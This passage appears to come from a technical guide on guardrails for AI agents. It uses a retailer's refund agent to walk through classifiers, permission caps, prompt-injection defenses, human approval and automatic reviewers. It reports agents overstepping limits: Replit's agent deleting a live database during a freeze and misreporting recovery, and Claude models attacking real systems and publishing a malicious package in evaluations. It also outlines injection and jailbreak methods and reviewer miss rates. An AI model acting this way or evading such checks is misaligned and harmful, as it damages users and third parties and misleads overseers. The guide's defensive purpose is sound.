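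*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers that evaluates each reply together with the question, since some harmful replies look innocent alone. In its first stage, a classifier that uses very little compute checks all traffic based on the model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

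| Version | Resistance to attacks | Refusals on live traffic | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 estimated hours of attempts | About 44% | Higher than the next version, which used a smaller model |
| Improved version, 2025 | Success of automated jailbreaks cut from 86% to under 5% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
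| Successor, 2026 | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous generation's added cost |

A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most questions in a field. A company can easily make a system safer by having it refuse more requests, but few customers would put up with one that turned away 44% of them, as the prototype did. The previous generation added about 24% to computing costs, while its successor adds less than 1%.

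The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the new design achieved. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older system for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. An intermediate design without the cheapest classifier refused 0.036%, slightly less than the new design. The reduction in cost is much larger.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but thin, because it depends on a single discovery. At the older system's rate of 0.019 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, testers would have found about four, and they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Anthropic also ran these tests itself, although it credits the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the nonprofit FAR.AI with attacking various versions. Because the results concern weapons, a retailer can't assume that a refund-fraud classifier would do as well,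 but the retailer could still copy the two-stage design.

### Determined attackers

Most tests use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can change an attack after it fails. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapted to the detector, and Shire and Kim's tests included none. In the bounty program for Anthropic's intermediate system, no participant found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

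If a classifier catches 80% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably do better. The retailer should count flags by account as well as by message, and transfer an account to an employee after the second flag. Attackers can open new accounts, so the refund tool also needs limits that hold even when every text check fails.

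## Limits on the agent's actions and approval by people

A refund that gets past every text classifier must still pass through the harness and the payment system before any money moves. Either can block it based on facts such as the amount or who owns the order, regardless of anyone's wording. The table shows how seven controls apply to the $40 kettle refund, in the order the retailer might apply them.

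| Question | What the retailer's software checks | Kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool available? | The harness offers the refund tool only in chats with a logged-in customer | Yes |
| Does the agent's account have permission? | The account can refund past orders but can't pay anyone else | Yes |
| Do the inputs match the order and the policy? | The order belongs to this customer, arrived less than 30 days ago and has no earlier refund | Yes, unless the check also compares the item with the complaint |
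| Is the amount under the cap? | $200 per refund | Yes |
| Does somebody have to approve it? | Damage claims without a photo go to an employee | Yes, and the employee accepts |
| Can the retailer undo it? | Payment system's rules on cancellation | Hardly, once the money has arrived |
| Does the result match the request? | Receipt against the approved call | Yes, $40 for the kettle |

The refund gets through every control that could have stopped it, because neither the input check nor employee 117 had the customer's complaint.

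Quick automatic checks run before human review, so that no employee spends 38 seconds on a refund that exceeds the cap. The harness should take the customer's identity from the login and never from the model's request. Otherwise a customer could ask about a neighbor's order, and the model might put the neighbor's email address into the lookup.

Reversibility determines how strict the other controls have to be, and the retailer can improve it. If the harness waits an hour before it sends a refund to the payment system, an employee can cancel a mistaken refund during that time. Few customers will notice the delay because refunds often take days to arrive.

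The agent needs more than one cap on refunds. Suppose it issues 100 refunds a day, worth $6,000 in total. With only a $200 cap on each refund, 100 refunds could cost $20,000, and an agent stuck in a loop could issue far more than 100. A daily cap of $9,000 would limit the loss and rarely block legitimate refunds. The retailer also needs a cap per order, because an agent that can't refund $250 at once may issue two refunds of $125 instead.

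### Rating the tools

OpenAI's guide to building agents recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool changes anything, whether the company can undo the change, which permissions the tool needs and how much money is at stake. For the refund agent, the ratings might look like this:

| Tool and use | Access | Reversible? | Money | Risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
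| Look up the customer's own orders | Read | Nothing to undo | None | Low | Runs freely |
| Look up anybody's orders | Read | No, since a leaked address stays leaked | None | High | Not offered |
| Email a standard text to the address on file | Write | No, but a correction can follow | None | Medium | Daily limit |
| Email any text to any address | Write | No | None directly | High | Not offered |
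| Refund up to $200, with any required photo | Write | Barely | Up to $200 | Medium | Rules and caps |
| Refund up to $200, required photo missing | Write | Barely | Up to $200 | High | Approval |
| Refund more than $200 | Write | Barely | Over $200 | High | Not offered; an employee handles it |

Each tool appears at least twice in the table because the risk depends on both the tool and its inputs. Looking up a customer's own order is harmless, but showing them someone else's order leaks data, so a single rating for "order lookup" would be either too strict or too lax. "Not offered" is the strongest control in the table and the easiest to implement, because the harness can't make the call, whatever message the model receives.

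### Limits in the instructions and limits in the environment

The retailer could instead write "never refund more than $200" into the agent's instructions. The model would probably follow this nearly every time, but if it didn't, the larger refund would go through.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible" (SFist, 2025). After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it.

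The freeze was only an instruction and did not change the agent's access to the live data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and improving its tools for restoring data. Masad said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to The Stack. With the databases separated, an agent that ignores a freeze can destroy only a test copy, unless it has another route to the live data. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

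The people running a system can also be wrong about its limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into practice computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic found the three incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, and it later found a fourth.

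The sentence about internet access restricted nothing and probably made matters worse, because the models could cite it as a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first considered the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its longer assessment in September also blamed the models for recklessly pursuing the task and explaining away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A company should therefore test its limits from inside the agent's environment, for example by trying to open an outside website or refund $201.

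For the refund agent, the main limits of this kind are:

- Narrow credentials. The agent's payment account can refund existing orders and do nothing else. The password stays in the harness, so it never appears in the text that the model receives.
- Restricted network access. The harness connects to the order database, the payment system, the mail service and the model provider. A hidden instruction to upload customers' addresses to some other website then fails.
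- Spending and step limits. The harness ends a run after, say, 15 model calls or $1 in model costs, whatever the model wants to do next.
- A sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where a program can reach only certain files and addresses. The refund agent has three fixed tools and runs no code of its own, so it can do without one. If the retailer later lets it write small programs to read customers' spreadsheets, those programs belong in a sandbox.

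When an agent needs internet access, the company can allow a short list of addresses and block the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on live systems after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Narrow credentials limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but a hidden instruction can still lead it to misuse the actions it is allowed to take. For example, an attached invoice could contain white text telling the agent to refund every order on the account, and each refund could be under the cap.

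CaMeL, a design that researchers introduced in 2025, addresses this by separating the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model doesn't see what they return.
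3. If the program has to extract something from untrusted text, such as an order number from an invoice, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the company's rules on which data may go where.

For step 4, the interpreter attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these tags as recording where the value came from and who may read it. The white text on the invoice can still corrupt a value, such as the order number, or make the program take a branch it already contains, but it can't add a new refund to the program.

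In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on systems of several cooperating agents, CaMeL cut the success rate of such attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent read a hidden instruction as data and passed it on in its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to zero.

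Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On a set of multi-step industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used no rules in step 4, which can lower the rate further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, in which GPT-5.2 completed 67% of them with the rules off and 38% with them on. The sample is small, but strict rules can block actions that the user requested. For example, if a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, a strict rule will block the payment because the details come from untrusted text.

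Small models do much worse with CaMeL because they often can't write the program it requires. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them small enough to run on a company's own computers. CaMeL reduced their average completion rate from 59% to 25% and increased the text they processed from 28,000 to 94,000 tokens per task.

CaMeL treats the user as trusted, but the refund agent's user is a customer who may be lying about a broken grinder. While CaMeL would protect the retailer against the white text on an invoice, only order checks, caps and approvals protect it against a dishonest customer.

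The refund agent's steps hardly vary, so the retailer can get much of the benefit with a simpler design. Its engineers can write the program once, with a lookup, a refund and an email in a fixed order, and use a model only to fill in fields such as the order number and the reason for the complaint. The agent would then handle unusual requests less well and have to pass more of them to employees.

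Xu and colleagues' alternative, CapLite, also has a useful rule that allows a write action only if the user has stated or confirmed the recipient, the amount and the item affected. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 28% of tasks. If a customer writes that her grinder is broken and asks for her money back, she hasn't given an order number or an amount. The agent would have to ask her to confirm a $40 refund, and she would notice that the amount was wrong because the grinder cost $85.

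### Pausing a run for approval

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has a standard procedure for approvals. OpenAI describes four steps, which for a refund without a photo look like this:

1. The model requests the refund. The toolkit finds that this call needs approval and records an interruption instead of running it.
2. The run returns a list of the waiting calls and a saved copy of its state. There may be no final answer yet, as OpenAI's *Results and state* points out, because the run hasn't finished.
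3. The retailer's own software shows the request to an employee and records the decision.
4. The software resumes the same run from the saved state, and the toolkit either issues the refund or informs the model of the rejection.

Resuming is safer than starting again with a new message, because in a new run the model might choose a different order or amount from the one the employee approved.

According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a tool can require approval for every call or use a function that decides from each call's inputs. OpenAI's example requires approval for any email whose subject contains "refund". The retailer should avoid such a rule for anything important, because the model writes the subject and could describe a refund without using that word. The amount and a missing photo are better grounds for requiring approval, provided that the harness takes the amount from the order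 system and checks the uploaded files for the photo.

The toolkit also lets a reviewer approve all later calls to the same tool. This is dangerous for refunds, because approving a $20 refund this way would also allow a later one for $190.

A refund request may wait overnight for approval. In the meantime, an employee may refund the same order by phone, so the harness should repeat the order and cap checks before it issues the refund. The retailer may also change the agent while the request is waiting. OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with the saved state so that the software can resume the run with the matching code.

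### Where the checks belong and what happens when one is down

Because the toolkit's input and output checks skip agents in the middle of a chain, OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that performs the action. If the retailer adds a second agent that handles exchanges and can refund price differences, a $200 cap in the refund agent's output check won't apply to it. A cap in the refund tool will apply to both agents. The best place for the cap is the payment system, where it also covers other software that issues refunds, such as an old nightly script.

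For agents that do security work, OpenAI also recommends refusing an action if its reviewer is unavailable or doesn't respond in time. The harness should block refunds in the same situation, as it should when a text check crashes. Otherwise, every refund during an outage would go through without review, and an attacker could try to cause an outage by flooding the reviewer with requests. At about four refunds an hour, blocking them during a two-hour outage would delay about eight customers.

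An agent should tell the customer whether a reviewer has refused a request or hasn't answered yet. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reports timeouts separately from refusals, with a message to the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. The refund agent can likewise truthfully tell an honest customer that her refund is waiting for review, rather than that the retailer has rejected her claim.

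### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were fine, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they read those more closely, although they also have more reasons to reject a plan than a permission request.

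An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers with something at stake might do better. But even if developers refused four times as often, they would still approve nearly half of such commands.

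Interviews and bug reports suggest that asking people to approve an agent's actions doesn't ensure that they review them. Software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 bug reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do.

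*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has already approved 300 harmless requests when a malicious one arrives. Asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe.

The best remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. If the retailer's employees approved all 3,000 refunds a month at 38 seconds each, they would spend 32 hours on it and soon stop reading the requests. If only the 300 (again, an illustrative number) without a photo needed approval, employees would review roughly ten refunds a day and spend about three hours a month on them.

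*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the facts needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as with the kettle refund. The screen should therefore show the employee the customer's own words, her other recent orders and any earlier refunds next to the proposed refund.

It also helps if the employee can do more than accept or reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's service for building agents that hands control to a person, who can change the inputs or add information. With that option, employee 117 could have changed the kettle to the grinder.

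The retailer can measure how well its approvals work by copying the experiment. Once a week, its software could put a refund for the wrong item into each employee's queue, with payment disabled. An employee who approves four out of five such refunds provides little protection, and the company should know that before it relies on approvals for larger amounts.

### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI now each offer a separate model that takes over most approvals in their coding agents. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex feature of the same name as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent stays in the same sandbox and only the reviewer changes.

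Claude Code's version, auto mode, uses a model to review actions in two stages, as Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quick yes-or-no filter, which is set to favor blocking, checks each action that the fixed rules haven't already allowed. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%.

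The two companies give their reviewers different information. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach the reviewer. Codex's reviewer also receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. A reviewer for refunds would need at least the order record to recognize a refund on the wrong item.

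| Reviewer | Dangerous cases tested | Miss rate | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first published figures | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, first published figures | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 7%, down from 12% | Not reported |
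| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial actions that went too far | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The figures for Auto-review come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which counts a false block whenever the reviewer refused something that a user had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, some of those refusals may have been right. The two false-block rates also cover different sets of actions, because Auto-review's includes only requests to leave the sandbox.

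The 17% is the most informative miss rate because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

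In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. Combining the two would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, which suggests that tired reviewers add very little to a working classifier.

Some of the other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode and may have used manual approval for different work. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude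 models, so the test hardly shows what auto mode contributed.

Anthropic says auto mode would also have stopped two of the three main incidents in the misconfigured tests, which leaves one that only a closed network or another safeguard would have prevented. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and their own testers misled it.

If 0.4% of reviewed actions are falsely blocked, a session with 100 reviewed actions has a one-in-three chance of at least one false block. Both products therefore return the refusal to the agent with a reason and let it look for a safer way. In Trębacz and colleagues' example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Of the seven it refused, the agent found an acceptable alternative for four and asked the user about the other three.

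A refund reviewer with auto mode's first published error rates would wrongly stop about 12 of 3,000 legitimate refunds a month and miss about two of ten unauthorized ones. It might do better or worse, since no one has shown that results from coding carry over to shops. It would also need different instructions, because Claude Code's reviewer treats the user's messages as evidence of permission, and a customer who demands $200 has no authority to approve the refund. The retailer could run such a reviewer for a month without letting it block anything and compare its decisions with those of attentive employees.

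### When to hand the case to a person

Approval covers a single action, while escalation hands the whole case to a person. OpenAI's guide gives two reasons to escalate, repeated failure and high risk. A customer's request for a person is another reason.

The harness should count failures, because an agent that has misunderstood a case may not recognize that it is failing. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex stops after three in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. For the refund agent, useful signals include two tool errors, two refused refunds, or a lookup that returns the same result after the customer corrects the agent. The last signal would have applied to the Keeta customer, because the same wrong order came up again after the correction.

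High risk covers refunds above the cap, suspected fraud, and problems that a refund can't settle. If the customer writes that the cracked grinder cut her hand, an employee should read that message the same day, even if the refund is routine.

OpenAI's guide suggests keeping people involved in high-risk actions until the company has more confidence in the agent. The retailer could have employees approve every refund for the first two weeks, which would take about an hour a day for 100 refunds. It could then drop the requirement for the types of refund that employees rarely had to correct, as long as their responses to the planted mistakes show that they were reading what they approved.

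The agent should transfer a customer to a person the first time she asks. It can ask for an order number while she waits, but it shouldn't try again to solve the problem or make her repeat the request. Transfers take employees' time and don't always improve the outcome. Only a controlled comparison can measure their effect.

Before the employee takes over, the harness has to cancel or freeze any pending action. Otherwise the customer may get two refunds for the grinder, one that the employee issues by hand and one when an approval from the night before goes through. The employee should receive the customer's request, the receipts for everything the agent has already done, and the reason for the transfer. If nobody is on duty, the agent can tell the customer when someone will reply, and the refund waits until then.

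## How several guardrails work together

No single check stops every harmful refund, so companies combine several. OpenAI recommends this in its guide because it considers one guardrail alone unlikely to protect an agent well enough.

Suppose the retailer puts three checks in front of its refund tool: a classifier that reads the customer's message, a model that reviews the proposed refund, and a fraud model that scores the request. They miss 20%, 10% and 30% of harmful cases (illustrative figures). If the misses are independent, the share that passes all three is

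0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%

With 10 harmful cases a month, fewer than one a year would get through.

But a request that fools the classifier may also be hard for the other two. Suppose the reviewer misses 50% of the cases that pass the classifier, and the fraud model misses 80% of those that pass both:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8%

Now nearly ten harmful cases a year get through, although each check can still have the same overall miss rate as before. A company that tests its checks one at a time can't tell these two situations apart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

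### How often two checks miss the same case

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks that examine the same input. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one check misses 20% of cases and another misses 10%, together they miss 2% when ρ is 0 and 6.8% when ρ is 0.4. Even 6.8% is lower than the 10% that the stronger check misses alone. Correlation reduces the benefit of a second check, but some remains as long as each catches something the other misses.

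*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 1,119 agent actions, such as commands that delete data or expose passwords. Four language models and a set of 174 fixed rules judged each action. The correct decision was to block 560 of them.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
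| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two models missed almost five times as many cases together as multiplication predicts. Using models from different companies barely helped.

A check's accuracy on its own also did not reliably predict how much it added to the stack. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but added nothing to a stack with three models, which already caught those cases. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone, but caught two or three that the three models missed.

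Yang's result doesn't show that rules and models always fail independently. Developers had tuned the rules on some of the test cases, and the rules missed 53% of cases from less familiar areas. On another team's collection of risky commands, the misses of rules and models overlapped considerably, though less than those of two models. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapted to the checks.

### What makes checks fail together

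Language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more when models shared a developer or base architecture, and when the models were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. If the retailer upgrades two of its checks to newer models, each may miss fewer cases, but the two may have a larger share of their misses in common.

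Detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer also make correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that their errors were at least as correlated as those of written answers (0.28 against 0.25).

Two safeguards can fail together even if their developers share no code or training data, because some cases are hard for all safeguards. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of chatbot safeguards, case difficulty explained 71% of the association between pairs of safeguards, excluding pairs with the main classifier.

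Checks can also fail together because they depend on the same faulty input, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that redundant barriers are not necessarily independent. In the kettle refund, the refund check, employee 117 and the output check all relied on the wrong order from the lookup tool, so three more checks with the same input would probably have approved the refund too.

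Fixed rules, withheld permissions and human reviewers are more independent of a language model because they work differently from one. A $200 cap applies however persuasive the customer's message is. An account without permission to pay strangers can't pay them even if every classifier fails. A human reviewer adds less protection if the approval screen shows only the information the automatic checks used, as in the kettle case.

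### Many steps and many attempts

Even a small risk per step adds up over a long run. If each step has an independent chance *p* of a harmful error that gets past the checks, the chance of at least one such error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.5%, that comes to about 3.4% for the seven model and tool calls of the simple kettle run, and about 9.5% for a 20-step run. To keep the 20-step run at 1%, the retailer would need a risk of about 0.05% per step. False blocks add up the same way, so a check that wrongly stops 0.5% of steps interrupts about 9.5% of good 20-step runs.

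When failures are correlated, the independence formula is too optimistic for layers that back each other up, but somewhat pessimistic for a sequence of steps in which any failure does harm. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) works through an example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, at least one step would fail in 9.75% of runs, and both would fail in 0.25%. With the correlation measured in the paper, the failures bunch together in the same runs, so these figures become 8.33% and 1.67%.

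An attacker can also try again. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic for an older Claude model that operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% had worked by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, nearly every attack would have worked within 30 attempts. Safeguards reduced the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%, a real improvement but still poor protection against a persistent attacker.

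Newer models resist such attacks better. In one outside test reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, 2.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor.

### What extra checks cost

More checks also stop more honest customers. If the retailer's three checks wrongly block 1%, 2% and 1% of legitimate conversations, and do so independently, together they stop

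1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 3.95%

That is about 395 of 10,000 conversations a month. If the checks flagged the same customers as often as possible, the figure would be 200, or 2%, so overlap reduces false blocks.

This calculation assumes that each check receives the same input as it would alone, but in a real stack an earlier check may change the text. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their seven safeguards would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%. The prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary customers would be refused less often, but the gap between the estimate and the result shows why a company should test the whole stack.

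*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses for its agents. In tests, adding a list of forbidden requests to the classifier's list of permitted ones cut the miss rate from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised the false-block rate from 3.6% to 8.2%. At those rates, if 10 of every 10,000 monthly conversations were harmful, the second list would stop about one more harmful conversation every four months and block about 460 more legitimate ones every month.

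The cost in computing and time varies widely:

- Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, put four defenses around an agent's memory and found that they used 4.5% more tokens. All of the increase came from the two that called a language model.
- *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four defenses added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, to a workflow with six agents.
- In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested agents that control robots, the slowest guardrail made tasks take 20 times as long.

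Suppose the retailer's three checks take 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4 seconds and together cost one cent per run. They add 2 seconds if run one after another, or 1.5 seconds if run at the same time. Computing costs $100 a month, while the 395 false blocks cost $1,975 at $5 of employee time each, or about 20 cents per conversation. A cheaper model would therefore save little compared with a lower false-block rate.

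### Layered defenses in tests with agents

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 configurations of up to four defenses against instructions hidden in the data that agents read. It measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed ordinary tasks when there was no attack. Two other studies measured the same two rates for a single defense. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested strict rules for tool calls, and *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter for injected instructions.

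| Study | Defense | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Markers around outside text, plus fewer available tools | 13.3% → 0.4% | 80.0% → 77.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four layers, including two that clean tool results | 13.3% → 0.0% | 80.0% → 5.0% |
| *LEANGUARD* | Strict rules, direct attacks in six fields | 59.9% → 2.5% | 60.2% → 24.3% |
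| *AutoDojo* | One injection filter, fixed attacks | Under 10% → 0.0% | 89.5% → 54.4% |

The four-layer stack stopped every attack mainly because the agent could hardly do anything. Chen and colleagues examined the agent's 38 failed tasks and attributed 30 to interactions between the defenses. In one case from a related test, a defense added a marker to all outside text, including the file number "3". The agent then asked for a nonexistent file whose number included the marker. A refund agent could fail similarly if a privacy filter removed an order number that looked like a phone number and the refund check then rejected the request because the order number was missing.

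Chen and colleagues repaired some of this damage by preserving information about where the cleaned text came from. Task completion in the four-layer stack rose from 5% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded. But when attacks were written for each particular stack, the original four-layer stack and the two-layer stack both let through 8% of them.

How a check responds to a problem also affects how many tasks the agent completes. In *AgentVisor* (2026), an agent that only blocked suspicious requests completed none of its tasks under direct attack and 13% under indirect attack. When it could remove the malicious part and continue, it completed 86% and 67%, respectively.

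### More layers or fewer?

More layers can help because attacks vary and checks sometimes crash. A classifier may recognize a manipulative message, while restricted permissions limit the damage from one it misses. OpenAI advises companies to start with the risks they know about and add guardrails when they find new failures. The checks don't have to be fully independent, since even correlated ones can catch different cases.

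The 5% completion rate and the maintenance work are both arguments against large stacks. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes a payments system in which different teams wrote similar privacy rules that gradually diverged, and each fix had to go into several services. Each extra service also added occasional delays. A long list of checks may also lead managers to trust a figure like 0.6% that nobody has measured.

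A single good check can sometimes stop most attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that one language model with a careful prompt reduced attack success from 55% to below 1% on a fixed benchmark, with under 1% false alarms. Chen and colleagues used PromptArmor as one of the cleaners in the stack that completed 5% of tasks, so a check that works well alone can still perform poorly when combined with others.

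The type of check seems to matter more than the number. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compared defenses for an older OpenAI model that completed 67% of tasks without protection. With an injection classifier, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time and task completion fell to 42%. When the agent could use only the tools relevant to its task, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time and task completion was 70%. The retailer should probably start with permissions and caps, add one model-based reviewer, and require evidence before adding a second.

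### Choosing thresholds from costs

A check should block a case when the expected loss from letting it through is greater than the expected loss from stopping it. If *M* is the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false block, the break-even probability that the case is harmful is

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a harmful refund costs $200 and a false block costs $5, the retailer should block any action with more than about a 2.4% chance of being harmful (5/205).

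A classifier's score is usually not a probability, so the retailer has to check how often conversations in each score range have turned out to be harmful. In the illustrative figures for its safety classifier, 3 attacks and 90 innocent customers scored between 0.80 and 0.95, so 3.2% of those conversations were harmful. Between 0.50 and 0.80, there were 1 attack and 400 innocent customers, so 0.25% were harmful. By this rule too, 0.80 is the best of the three thresholds. If a successful attack cost $5,000, the break-even point would fall to 0.1%, and 0.50 would be better.

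Each later check needs its own calculation, based on the cases that reach it. After the classifier stops eight of ten attacks, only two remain among about 9,900 conversations. A second check that flags 1% of those conversations would stop about 99 honest customers and catch at most two attacks.

Two checks can also be combined so that an action is blocked only if both flag it. The second stage of Anthropic's auto mode cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% for real actions that went too far. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second stage would let through about one more of them and avoid blocking about 810 harmless ones. That is worthwhile unless a miss is nearly 800 times as harmful as a false block.

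### Recording verdicts before enforcing them

A new check can first run in shadow mode, where it examines live conversations and records what it would have done, but blocks nothing. Uber first runs a new version of its guardrail this way on sampled traffic, then lets it enforce decisions on a limited scale, and only then makes it the active version. If something goes wrong, Uber keeps or restores the previous version.

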